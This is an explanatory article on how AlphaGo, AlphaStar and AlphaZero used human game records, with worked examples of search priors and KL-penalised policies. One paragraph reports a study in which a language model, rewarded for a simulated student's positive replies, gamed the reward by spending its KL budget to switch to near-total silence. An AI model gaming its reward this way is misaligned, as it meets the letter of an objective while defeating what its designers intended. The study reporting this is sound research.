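# Human game data in AlphaGo and AlphaStar: search priors, KL penalties and why AlphaZero dropped them

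## Human policies, tree search and the KL penalty

DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, built AlphaGo to play Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional on the full-sized board. DeepMind also built AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, put up buildings and command armies in real time. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of the players on the game's public ladder. Both programs began by learning from records of human games. Between them, in 2017 and 2018, DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero and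 AlphaZero, which used no human games and became stronger at Go than AlphaGo. The reasons DeepMind stopped using human games and later returned to them have a lot to do with how each program used them.

### Policies, values and self-play

Each of these programs contains a policy, a rule that gives every available action a probability in a given situation. In Go, the situation is the position on the board, and a policy might give 0.6 to one point, 0.3 to another and divide the rest among the other legal moves. The policy is a neural network, a function with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Choosing an action is harder in StarCraft, because each action specifies what to do, with which units, where on the map and when to act next. Vinyals and colleagues estimate that there are about 10^26 possible choices per step.

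A value function estimates how likely a player is to win from a given position. That chance depends on how both sides play from there, so a value function is defined for a particular way of playing. A professional may easily win from a position that a beginner would lose. Games like Go also have an optimal value function, which gives the result under perfect play, but nobody can compute it for a game of that size. A network can instead learn the average result when a known policy plays both sides.

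Imitation is one of the two main ways to train a policy. For each position in a recorded game, it adjusts the network's weights to make the move the human chose slightly more probable, and it repeats this over millions of positions. The result is called a supervised policy or an imitation policy. This training does not reward winning, so the network learns common mistakes along with good habits. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined the Maia chess networks, each of which imitates players in a narrow band of ratings. The weakest Maia networks seem to play better than the people they copy, probably because averaging over many players removes individual blunders. The strongest, trained on players rated 1900 to 1999, plays worse than those players except in very fast games. Good players calculate ahead, and a network that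 only predicts the next move captures that poorly.

In reinforcement learning, a program acts and receives a reward, and training makes the actions that led to reward more probable. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as learning by playing against copies or past versions of the program itself. In AlphaGo's version, a win counted +1 and a loss −1, and training made every move in a won game slightly more probable and every move in a lost game slightly less probable. This is crude for any one game, since good moves in lost games also become less probable, but over many games the better moves are favored. Because the reward doesn't measure similarity to human play, self-play can move a policy away from human habits.

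### Looking ahead with tree search

A policy can choose a move without looking ahead, but strong Go programs also search through possible continuations. They cannot check them all, because a Go position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) samples them instead. *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues, 2021) divides each round of the search into four steps. The program first follows moves from the current position through the tree it has already stored, preferring moves with good results so far but also trying rarely tried ones. It then adds a new position at the end of that path. Next, it estimates who would win from there, which the original method does by playing random moves until the game ends. Finally, it adds the result to the running average of every move along the path.

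After thousands of rounds, the program has explored promising lines deeply and barely touched poor ones. The program can stop at any time and play the move that looks best. This method dates from 2006 and took Go programs from average to advanced amateur level.

The search can use a value function to evaluate the new position directly, so it does not have to reach the end of the game. It can also use a policy to supply the search prior, the probability a move has before any search. This prior determines how early and how often the search tries the move. With a good prior, the search spends almost no time on most of the 250 moves.

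### Four uses of human games

Human games can enter such a program in four places, and AlphaGo and AlphaStar between them used all four.

Human games can provide a starting point for self-play. For both AlphaGo and AlphaStar, DeepMind trained a supervised policy on human games, copied its weights into a second network and continued training that network through self-play. The first self-play games were therefore already sensible, and their results carried some information. But initialization doesn't constrain later updates, so any of them can erode what the network learned from human play.

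Policies trained on human games can also provide the search prior. AlphaGo ran such a policy at each new position in its search tree, so human habits affected its play while it was choosing a move. The search could override those habits, because a move that people rarely play gets few early visits but gets more if those visits turn out well.

AlphaStar was trained with a KL penalty, a term in the training loss that grows as the learning policy moves away from a fixed reference policy, in this case the supervised policy. It had no search prior because it did no search. The penalty applies throughout training, and afterward it affects play only through the trained weights.

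Finally, human games can supply goals. In some of its training games, AlphaStar received a strategy statistic, z, that summarised one human game by its opening build order (the first 20 buildings and units) and the units, buildings, effects and upgrades that appeared in it. AlphaStar then earned a pseudo-reward, a reward for something other than winning, for following that plan. Such a goal constrains the outline of a game but not how AlphaStar handles its units, whereas the KL penalty acts on the probabilities of individual actions.

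AlphaStar combined three of these uses, so its final rating cannot show how much each one mattered. Finding that out requires ablations, which are experiments that add or remove one component and measure the difference.

### What KL divergence measures

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Write π(a) for the probability that the learning policy gives to action a, and h(a) for the probability that the human policy gives it, meaning the supervised policy trained on human games. Then

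KL(π‖h) = Σ π(a) · log(π(a) / h(a)),

where the sum runs over all actions. The result is zero when the two policies agree everywhere and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) interprets KL(π‖h) in terms of an observer who sees the actions and tries to work out whether π or h chose them. When π is playing, KL(π‖h) is the average amount of evidence the observer gets for π. One nat of evidence multiplies the odds in favor of π by about 2.7.

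KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Reverse KL, KL(π‖h), averages over the learning policy's actions, so it grows when the policy takes actions that people rarely take. Forward KL, KL(h‖π), averages over people's actions, so it grows when the policy has stopped taking actions that people take.

Suppose people choose among three moves in a position with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A policy that always plays the first move leaves out two human moves but adds no new ones. Its reverse KL is 0.51 nats and its forward KL is infinite. A second policy keeps the human proportions 90% of the time and spends the other 10% on a fourth move that nobody plays. Its forward KL is 0.11 nats and its reverse KL is infinite.

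### The best policy under a penalty

A KL penalty turns the choice of a policy into a trade. The policy should maximise

expected value − λ · KL(π‖h),

where λ sets the price of departing from human play. Jacob and colleagues use this objective for the board game Diplomacy. The best policy has a simple form:

π(a) is proportional to h(a) · exp(V(a)/λ),

with V(a) the value of action a.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula from the derivative of the objective with respect to π(a), which is V(a) − λ(log(π(a)/h(a)) + 1). At the optimum this derivative must be the same for every action, because otherwise shifting probability from one action to another would improve the objective. Solving for log π(a) gives log h(a) + V(a)/λ plus a constant, and taking exponentials gives the formula. The objective is strictly concave, so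 there is only one optimum.

If the three moves from the earlier example have values (chances of winning) of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the best move is the one people like least.

| Move | Human probability | Value | Best policy at λ = 1 | Best policy at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.79 |

At λ = 1 the three products h(a) · exp(V(a)/λ) are 0.99, 0.55 and 0.25, and dividing each by their sum gives the fourth column. The resulting policy is only 0.008 nats from the human policy, and its chance of winning rises from 57% to about 59%. At λ = 0.1 the exponents are ten times larger, and move C becomes the most likely. The chance of winning rises to 83%, at a distance of 1.37 nats. Always playing C would win 90% of the time, but the distance would grow to 2.30 nats, and at this λ the added penalty would outweigh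 the 7-point gain in winning chance.

Under this formula, if people never play a move, so that h(a) is zero, the best policy never plays it either, however good it is. This is one reason a reference policy needs to be broad. If two moves have equal values, their relative probabilities stay the same as in the human policy, whatever λ is. If their values differ, λ determines whether value or human probability has more influence. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that two actions are equally likely when the gap in their values equals λ times the gap in their log human probabilities. Moves A and C therefore swap ranks at λ ≈ 0.22.

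When λ is very small, even a small reward advantage makes the choice nearly certain. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, λ is 0.001, and a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one of two otherwise equal options more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. V and λ enter the formula only as the ratio V/λ, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ. Values of λ are therefore hard to compare between systems that score their games differently.

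The search prior and the KL penalty are related. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill, Altché and colleagues, 2020) showed that, in the kind of search AlphaGo and AlphaZero use, the share of visits each move receives approximates the solution of a penalised problem like the one above, with the search prior as the reference policy. The λ in that problem shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of simulations, so a human prior has less influence the longer the search runs. Running a hundred times more simulations cuts λ about tenfold, which is the step from λ = 1 to λ = 0.1 in the example.

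Their version uses forward KL, which gives a different solution, π(a) = λ · h(a) / (α − V(a)), where α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. For the three moves at λ = 0.1, this gives 0.15, 0.10 and 0.76, not far from the reverse-KL answer. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that in training with rewards, the strength of the penalty and the size of the rewards matter more than the direction of the KL. In their view, the common textbook description of reverse KL as "mode-seeking" (settling on one favourite) and forward KL as "mass-covering" (keeping some probability on every option) is a poor guide there. Jacob and colleagues, who worked with both directions, likewise did not find the exact form critical.

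### How small departures add up

The calculations so far have covered a single decision. The probability of a sequence of actions is the product of the probabilities at each step, and a logarithm turns that product into a sum. The KL divergence over a whole game is therefore the expected sum of the divergences at each step.

A divergence of 0.01 nats per step is small, but it adds up over a long game. If people split evenly between two options, a policy that picks one of them 57% of the time diverges from them by about this much. In Go, where each player makes about 75 moves, the total is 0.75 nats, and an observer who had watched the whole game would have odds of only about two to one on which policy had been playing. A StarCraft game involves thousands of actions. Over 5,000 steps, the total is 50 nats, and the odds are about 5 × 10^21 to one.

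The even split shows how this can happen without any one action looking strange. Over 5,000 such choices, a human would pick the favoured option about 2,500 times, give or take 35. The policy would pick it about 2,850 times, which no human would do, but a spectator who saw any ten seconds of the game would notice nothing. Even the cautious λ = 1 policy from the table would diverge from human play by 0.008 nats per decision, which adds up to about 41 nats over 5,000 similar decisions.

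The weight on the KL penalty, λ, limits how far the policy can move from human play over a whole game. Suppose training maximizes the chance of winning minus λ times the KL from the human policy over the game. The human policy itself has no penalty, so the best policy must raise the chance of winning by at least as much as its own penalty. That chance cannot rise by more than 1, so the total KL cannot exceed 1/λ, which is 10 nats at λ = 0.1 and 50 nats at λ = 0.02. A designer who considers only the penalty per action can easily end up with a total that permits almost any play.

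A policy can also spread its departures from the human policy unevenly. Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher, rewarded it when a simulated student's replies sounded positive, and gave it a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. It used much of the budget early on to switch to near-total silence, which was unlikely at first but added little KL once it had begun. They also proved that an idealised imitator of humans must assign some probability to acts those humans would never commit in unfamiliar situations, so staying close to the imitator does not guarantee staying close to the people. Both results are only analogies for StarCraft, because the theorem concerns an idealised imitator and the experiment used text, but KL sums over steps in StarCraft too.

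### Strength and humanlikeness

Elo, the usual scale for rating players' strength from their results, uses the difference between two ratings to predict a win rate. A player rated 230 points above an opponent is expected to win about 79% of their games. MMR, the scale on StarCraft II's public ladder, works similarly.

Humanlikeness is how closely a program's play resembles that of people. A program may choose the same individual moves as people do, or follow the same strategies, such as a familiar opening or mix of units. In a video game, it may also resemble people in its physical handling, which includes how fast it acts, how precisely it clicks and how much of the map it sees at once. A program can be humanlike in one of these ways but not another. For example, it might copy a professional's build order but control its army more precisely than any person could.

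The standard measure for single moves is move-prediction accuracy, the share of positions in which a program's top choice is the move the human played. *Chessformer* (2026) uses it for Maia-3, a recent chess network trained to predict human moves. *Matilda* (2026) reports that the larger version of Maia-3 matches 52% of moves by players rated 900 to 1200 and 61% of moves by players rated 2500 to 2800.

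Scores like these look low because people choose different moves in the same position. Where they split 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, no predictor can be right more than 60% of the time on average. The measure is also blunt, because it depends only on each policy's favourite move. In the worked example, the λ = 1 policy shares the human policy's favourite move, so it also scores 60%, even though it would diverge from the human policy by tens of nats over a long game. The λ = 0.1 policy favours move C and scores 10%.

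Jacob and colleagues found that strength and humanlikeness don't always trade off against each other. On its own, the Maia network for players rated 1900 to 1999 predicted 53.2% of their chess moves. A short tree search with that network as its prior raised the figure to 54.3%. Many of the search settings they tried both predicted human moves better than the network alone and beat it in play, some in more than 90% of games. Strong players look ahead, so a little search made the model more like them. When the researchers cut the weight on the human prior to a quarter of its best setting, accuracy dropped to 52.4%, below that of the network without search.

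## AlphaGo: a network trained on human games guides the search, to 2016

For about a decade before AlphaGo, Go programs had used human games to guide their search. Developers trained move predictors on expert game records and used the predictions to steer the search away from most of the roughly 250 legal moves in a position. AlphaGo did the same with a much better predictor and added a value function trained on self-play games.

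### Move predictors before AlphaGo

In *Bayesian Pattern Ranking for Move Prediction in the Game of Go*, Stern, Herbrich and Graepel (2006) described an early move predictor that relied on local shapes. They collected over 12 million arrangements of stones around points where experts had played in 181,000 professional games. Some arrangements covered only the nearest points and others most of the board. The program learned which shapes experts preferred over others and ranked the legal moves in a new position accordingly. The expert's move came first in 34% of test positions, in the top five in 66% and in the top 20 in 86%. Stern and colleagues suggested using the ranking to select moves for a search. Searching only the top 20 would skip more than nine-tenths of the legal moves but miss the expert's choice about one time in seven.

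A year later, Coulom's *Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go* reached 34.9% with only 652 games. It treats each move as a team of features, such as capturing stones, matching a known shape or lying close to the previous move. A move's strength is the product of its features' strengths, and its probability is that strength divided by the total for all legal moves. A program that always played the most probable move was, in Coulom's words, a "terribly weak Go player", because it made huge blunders among its good-looking moves.

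The same predictions were far more useful inside a search. Coulom's program Crazy Stone considered only the top-ranked moves at first and added more as it ran more simulations. The tenth-ranked move joined after about 2,000 simulations and the twentieth after about 60,000, so the search delayed unlikely moves but never ruled them out. On the full-sized board, Crazy Stone lost all 192 of its games against the older program GNU Go when it used the patterns only to make its random playouts more realistic. When the patterns also controlled which moves it searched, it won 37.5% of its games, and with four times as much time it won 57.1%.

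Deep neural networks then predicted human moves more accurately. Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, reached 41.1% accuracy on one collection of games and 44.4% on another. They wanted a program that worked more like a person, dismissing most moves on sight and thinking ahead only about the rest. They hid the previous moves from their networks because a network can score well by predicting that the next stone will land near the last one, while learning little about the position.

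*Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2015) described a 12-layer network that predicted 55% of expert moves. One author, a strong amateur ranked 6 dan, predicted 52%, plus or minus about six points, on a sample of the same positions. The expert's move was among the network's top ten 94% of the time. The network's inputs included how long ago each stone had been played and the player's rank, so it could be set to predict the moves of a weaker or stronger player. Against a fixed opponent, it won 49% of games when imitating a 1 dan amateur and 68% when imitating a 9 dan. When combined with a search of 100,000 simulations per move, it won 87% of games against the network without search. All four authors later worked on AlphaGo.

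Facebook's Darkforest searched a fixed shortlist of moves instead of widening it gradually as Coulom had. In *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, Tian and Zhu (2016) trained a network that predicted 57.1% of moves, and the shortlist contained the moves it rated most likely. The search ignored these probabilities when choosing among the shortlisted moves. The program played at a strong amateur level, but the shortlist sometimes left out the one local move that would have saved a group of stones, and searching longer could not restore it.

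### The four networks

DeepMind built AlphaGo's supervised policy first, training it on about 30 million positions from 160,000 games by players ranked 6 to 9 dan on the KGS Go Server, an online Go club. Training took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors. Silver and colleagues report that the policy predicted the human player's move with 57.0% accuracy, against a previous best of 44.4% from other research groups. DeepMind itself had reached 55% the year before, so most of the improvement predates AlphaGo.

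AlphaGo played its matches with a smaller network than the one that reached 57.0% accuracy. The larger network averaged its predictions over all eight rotations and reflections of the board, which took 55 milliseconds per position. The match network used one orientation at a time, took 5 milliseconds and was 55.4% accurate. When each network chose moves on its own, the larger one won 69% of games against the match network. When each guided AlphaGo's search, the larger one won 5%. Its small gain in accuracy did not make up for searching far fewer positions in the time allowed.

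AlphaGo evaluated positions partly by playing them out to the end, and even 5 milliseconds per move was too slow for this. DeepMind therefore trained a fast rollout policy on 8 million positions from another server, Tygem. The policy weighed small patterns around a move and around the previous move. It picked a move in 2 microseconds, with an accuracy of 24.2%.

The third network, the reinforcement-learned policy, has the same structure as the supervised policy and started from a copy of its weights. It played against earlier versions of itself, which DeepMind drew at random from a growing pool so that it would not learn to beat only its latest self. Training lasted one day and 1.28 million games. After each batch of games, the weights ρ moved in the direction

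Δρ ∝ Σ ∂ log p(a|s)/∂ρ · (z − v(s)),

where the sum runs over the moves played, p(a|s) is the probability the policy gave to move a in position s, and z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The baseline v(s) is the result to expect from that position. Subtracting it means that a win from a winning position earns little credit. DeepMind set it to zero at first and used the value network for it in a second round of training, which helped a little.

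This update has no KL term toward the supervised policy. Human play entered the training through the starting weights and the first opponent, which was the supervised policy itself, but the learning policy only had to beat that opponent, not resemble it. A KL penalty applied at each move would have replaced z with z − λ · log(p(a|s)/h(a|s)), where h is the supervised policy. With λ = 0.1, a move that the learning policy plays ten times as often as the supervised policy would earn 0.77 for a win, instead of the 1 it earned in AlphaGo. Silver and colleagues do not report how far the policy drifted from human play in its day of training.

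The policy trained by reinforcement learning won more than 80% of games against the supervised policy. Without any search, it won 85% of games against Pachi, an open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. Maddison and colleagues' earlier network, trained only on human games, had won 11% against Pachi.

DeepMind trained the value network last, and human games were a poor source of data for it. A Go game has about 200 positions but only one result, and successive positions differ by a single stone, so a value network trained on the KGS games memorised them. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind therefore generated 30 million self-play games and trained the network on one position from each, which brought the errors to 0.226 and 0.234.

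In each of these games, the supervised policy played the opening moves up to a randomly chosen point. The next move was completely random, and the reinforcement-learned policy then played the rest of the game for both sides. The value network was trained only on the position after the random move and the game's final result. It learned to predict how the stronger, reinforcement-learned policy would do from positions that the more humanlike supervised policy had mostly set up.

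### How the search used the prior

AlphaGo's search stores three numbers for every move a in a position s: the average result so far, Q(s,a), the number of visits, N(s,a), and the prior, P(s,a). At each step down the tree it follows the move with the largest

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(ΣN) / (1 + N(s,a)),

where ΣN is the total number of visits to all moves in that position and c is a constant, which DeepMind set to 5. The second term is a bonus for moves that the prior favours and the search has rarely tried. Each visit to a move shrinks its own bonus, while visits to other moves slowly raise it. A move with a good average result keeps attracting visits after its bonus has gone.

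The supervised policy supplied P. Running it took time, so AlphaGo added a position to its tree only after about 40 visits, and it used placeholder probabilities from a simpler pattern-based policy until the network's output was ready. It evaluated each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a game played out by the rollout policy. When time ran out, it played the most visited move, since a large visit count is harder to get by luck than a high average over a handful of visits.

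DeepMind also adjusted the supervised policy's probabilities with a "softmax temperature" of 0.67 before using them as a prior. On the usual definition, a temperature below 1 sharpens a distribution, so probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would become 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. But Silver and colleagues write the temperature as an exponent on the policy and don't define it further. If they meant a literal exponent, it would flatten the same probabilities to 0.52, 0.33 and 0.16. This small ambiguity matters to the question of whether a good prior is broad.

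Under this formula, a low prior holds a move back less as the search continues. With c = 5, an untried move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 gets a bonus of 0.005 after 100 visits to the position, 0.05 after 10,000 and 0.5 after 1,000,000. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so these bonuses equal 0.25, 2.5 and 25 percentage points of winning chance. After 100 visits, the search has almost no reason to try the move. After 1,000,000, it would try the move even if it seemed far worse than the alternatives.

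If all the moves look equally good, the search visits them in proportion to their priors, and the unlikely move gets its first visit after about 10,000 visits. If it starts out looking 2.5 points worse than the rest, its first visit comes after about 26,000. If the first visit shows the move to be five points better than everything else, and later visits confirm it, the search picks it every time for roughly the next 30,000 visits, by which point it has three-quarters of the total.

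A tournament between versions of AlphaGo gives some idea of how much the policy network contributed. The full single-machine program had an Elo rating of 2,890. Replacing the policy network with the placeholder probabilities lowered the rating to 2,077, a gap at which the full program should win about 99% of games. Removing the value network or the rollouts lowered it less, to 2,416 and 2,177 respectively. The 813-point drop is the difference between a good human prior and a crude one, not the effect of removing human data altogether, because the placeholder policy resembled the rollout policy, with more features, and the rollout policy had also learned from human games.

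AlphaGo's selection rule is still in use. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes searches over a language model's reasoning that add the same kind of bonus, based on prior and visit count, to an estimated value. The prior in these searches comes from the policy being trained.

### Move 37

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games, though he won two of five informal games at a faster pace. In March 2016 it played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and won four. The second game, on March 10, is famous for AlphaGo's move 37. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) says only that AlphaGo played several creative moves that surprised the expert commentators.

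History of Information quotes the AlphaGo team as saying that the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. In an account published by Google Arts & Culture, Fan Hui attributes the figure to AlphaGo's own calculations and says that no experienced player would have chosen the move. The figure is an estimate from a network trained on human games, not a count of how often people had played there.

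Move 37 is therefore a case where the search chose a move that its prior rated very unlikely. The arithmetic above suggests that this takes tens of thousands of visits, which a program running about 1,000 playouts per second on each processor thread can easily reach. This estimate is rough, because the constants come from the version that played Fan Hui and the published probability could be from before or after the temperature adjustment. If it is from before, and the adjustment sharpened the distribution, 1 in 10,000 would have become closer to 1 in a million.

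Bailey argues in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that AlphaGo must have learned the value of move 37 in self-play, since human games could not have taught it. This seems mostly right, because the value network was trained on games that the reinforcement-learned policy finished. But half of each evaluation came from playouts by the rollout policy, which was trained on human games, and the search looked many moves ahead. This lookahead can find a strong move even if no network was trained on anything like it. The published accounts don't separate these contributions.

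Lee's move 78 helped him win the fourth game, and the AlphaGo team gave that move the same 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. AlphaGo used the human prior for both its own moves and its opponent's replies, so its search also took longer to first try replies that people rarely play. This may be part of why AlphaGo lost the game, though the team's statement doesn't explain the loss.

### The weaker player was the better guide

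DeepMind's reinforcement-learned policy beat the supervised policy in more than 80% of games, but AlphaGo played worse with it as the search prior than with the supervised policy. The value network, however, worked better when trained on the results of games played by the reinforcement-learned policy than on those of games played by the supervised one. Silver and colleagues report both findings without win rates, so the size of either effect is unknown.

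They say the first result is "presumably" because people "select a diverse beam of promising moves", while reinforcement learning optimises for the single best one. The two policies have the same structure and take the same time to run, so speed, which had mattered so much for the 57.0% network, cannot be the reason.

The training objective does push the policy in the direction they describe. If it rewards only winning, with no penalty for departing from a broad reference policy, the best policy puts all its probability on the move with the highest value. A program that plays straight from its policy loses nothing by this, because it can only play one move anyway. But when the favourite is wrong, a search can take much longer to explore a better move. The exploration bonus grows with the square root of the visits to the position, so a move with a tenth of the prior needs the position to be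 visited a hundred times as often to reach the same bonus.

A policy could rank the best move first in 60% of positions but give it a probability of only 0.001 in the others. Another could rank the best move first in only half of positions but always give it a probability of at least 0.1. The first would probably beat the second without search, but the second would be the better prior because the search could correct its mistakes quickly.

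It is harder to show that AlphaGo's two policies differed in this way. Maddison and colleagues found that their network's top ten moves included the expert's move 94% of the time, which fits the idea that human games teach a broad and sensible shortlist. But the expert's move isn't always the best one, and nobody has published the same figure for the reinforcement-learned policy. Silver and colleagues also describe the supervised policy as one of the "noisier" sources of moves that made the value network's training positions more diverse, which fits the idea but isn't a measurement.

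Darkforest's results count against the simplest version of the explanation, that more variety is always better. With 1,000 simulations per move and a shortlist of up to 20 moves, the basic Darkforest network with search beat the same network without search in 84.8% of games. When Tian and Zhu cut the shortlist to three, it won 91.6%. The same cut raised their strongest network's win rate even more, from 62.8% to 79.2%. A short search does better by going deep on a few good moves. The tests suggest that a prior has to be broad in the right places, but they don't refute the idea of a diverse beam, because Darkforest treated all shortlisted moves alike, whereas AlphaGo could keep many unlikely moves and search them very little.

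The closest thing to a direct test comes from Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) trained two networks to imitate a tree search that ran 10,000 simulations per move. One learned only which move the search chose, while the other learned how the search divided its visits among all the moves, so a close second choice counted almost as much as the first. They predicted the search's chosen move about equally well, with errors of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the one trained on visits was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger.

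So the moves a good player nearly chose contain useful information. But Anthony and colleagues measured this by having each network play its top-rated move without search, so the 50 points don't directly show which of the two would make the better prior. They then used the stronger type of network as a prior, and the search that used it won 97% of games against the same search without it. Doubling the number of simulations, by comparison, gave a win rate of only 56%. The network had never seen a human game, so at least in Hex on a small board, a program can learn an effective prior from its own search.

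Anthony and colleagues also tuned the temperature of their network's probabilities to suit the search, because they saw no reason why the raw probabilities should give the best bonus. Tuning could also be an alternative explanation for AlphaGo's result. Silver and colleagues don't say whether they tuned the temperature and the constant c separately for the reinforcement-learned policy. If they kept settings that suited the supervised policy, flattening the stronger policy's probabilities might have closed some of the gap. It wouldn't necessarily have closed all of it, because flattening keeps the order of the moves, so a good move that training had ranked below dozens of bad ones would stay below them.

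The presumption is therefore plausible but untested, and it is more about the prior's breadth than its origin. Human games were the source of breadth available to DeepMind in 2015.

The result for the value function is easier to understand. A stronger policy loses fewer won positions, so the results of its games better indicate who is really ahead. A search can correct a wrong prior by visiting other moves, but it can correct a biased evaluation only by reaching positions where the evaluation is more accurate or the game is over.

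### Why the visits follow a penalised optimum

The match between AlphaGo's visits and a KL-penalised optimum comes from a short piece of algebra in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*. Let A be the number of legal moves and N the total number of visits. Grill and his co-authors define the visit share of a move as

v(a) = (1 + N(a)) / (A + N),

which counts one extra visit for each move to avoid dividing by zero. Putting this into AlphaGo's selection rule turns the quantity the search maximises into

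Q(a) + λ · P(a)/v(a), with λ = c · √N / (A + N).

The forward-KL objective is Σ v(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(P‖v), and its derivative with respect to v(a) is exactly Q(a) + λ · P(a)/v(a). The search therefore gives each new visit to the move that raises this objective fastest. That move always has a smaller share of the visits than it would have at the optimum, so the shares keep moving toward the optimum. If the optimum stayed fixed, no share would be off by more than (A − 1)/(A + N), where A is the number of moves and N the number of visits. For 250 moves and 10,000 visits, that is about 2.4 percentage points.

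DeepMind's engineers had arrived at the rule by hand, without using this objective. With the objective, we can calculate when a good move overcomes a low prior. Suppose again that one of 250 moves has a prior of 1 in 10,000 and a value 0.1 higher than all the others, which is five percentage points of winning chance. If the search knew these values from the start, the best shares with c = 5 would be as follows.

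| Visits to the position | Penalty weight λ | Best share for the unlikely move |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 0.049 | 51% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 95% |

The prior almost entirely determines the move's best share until λ drops below the move's advantage in value, which happens here after about 2,000 visits. After that, the best share is close to 1 − λ/0.1, and the size of the prior hardly matters as long as it isn't zero. In a real search, the prior delays the move for longer, because the search can't estimate the move's value until it visits the move, and that first visit may take 10,000 simulations.

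Visit counts also match the optimum poorly in very short searches. With five simulations, each move's share of the visits must be a multiple of one fifth, and the search may not try most moves at all. Grill and colleagues tested this in the video game Ms. Pac-Man with MuZero, a later DeepMind program that uses the same search. At five simulations per step, a version that computed the exact penalised optimum scored much higher than one that relied on visit counts. At 50 simulations, with at most 18 actions to choose from, their scores were close.

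## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: why human games were dropped, 2017 to 2018

DeepMind removed human games from its Go programs in stages, while also making many other changes. AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, learned without any human games and beat every earlier version. DeepMind's experiments show only in part how much of its strength came from leaving out human games.

### From AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Zero

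*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, distinguishes four versions of AlphaGo, including AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui, and AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Fan's value network had learned from games played without search. For AlphaGo Lee, DeepMind trained the value network on the results of fast games that the whole program, search included, played against itself, and repeated this several times with the improved program. The value network behind move 37 had therefore learned from games played with search. AlphaGo Lee also had larger networks, which DeepMind trained for longer.

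AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017. It used the same learning algorithm, search and type of network as AlphaGo Zero, but its training started from a network trained on human games. It also kept AlphaGo Lee's rollouts and handcrafted inputs (facts about the position that programmers chose to compute for the network).

AlphaGo Zero started from random weights. Its inputs were the current board position, the previous seven positions, and whose turn it was. It used no rollouts, and a single network produced both the move probabilities and the estimate of who would win.

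### How the search replaced the human teacher

AlphaGo Fan's reinforcement learning made every move in a won game more probable, whether the move was good or bad. AlphaGo Zero instead learned from its own search, which gave it a separate training target for each position.

During a training game, the program ran 1,600 simulations before each move, using the current network for the search prior and the evaluations. The number of visits to each move determined a second policy, π, which was usually much stronger than the network's own probabilities, p, because the search had looked at what each move led to. The program chose its move from π and played on until the game had a winner, z. Training then moved p toward π and the network's predicted result, v, toward z. A better network made the next search stronger, which gave the network a better policy to copy. Quanta Magazine (2017) credited this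 feedback loop with making the learning efficient.

The training loss for one position is

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the error in the predicted result, where z is again +1 or −1. The last term discourages large weights θ, and DeepMind set c to 0.0001. The middle term is the cross-entropy, which equals KL(π‖p) plus an amount that does not depend on p, so reducing it brings the network's move probabilities p closer to the search's probabilities π. Supervised training on human games minimises the same term, with π set to 1 for the move the human chose and 0 for the rest. AlphaGo Zero's network therefore also learns by imitation, but it imitates a search that usually plays better than the network does and gets stronger as the network improves.

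For at least the first 30 moves of each game, π also recorded how the search had divided its visits among moves. Anthony and colleagues had found that this kind of target made their Hex network stronger. AlphaGo Fan's reinforcement-learned policy was trained without such a target, and DeepMind suspected that it was too narrow to guide a search well. AlphaGo Zero doesn't test that suspicion directly, but it shows that a program can learn an excellent prior for full-sized Go without human games.

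The self-play loop can start from a random network because every game of Go ends and the rules determine who won. The network's first evaluations are meaningless, but even games between random players contain some information about which positions tend to win. Near the end of a game, the search also reaches finished positions, which it can score exactly. Once the evaluations are slightly better than chance, the search can use them to choose better moves.

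### Why the starting policy matters less and less

Grill and colleagues showed that search approximates the best policy under a KL penalty, which helps explain why AlphaGo Zero did not need to start from human games. The penalty depends on how far the search's policy departs from the current network's, and training then moves the network toward the search's output. The next search is therefore penalised for departing from the updated policy rather than the original one.

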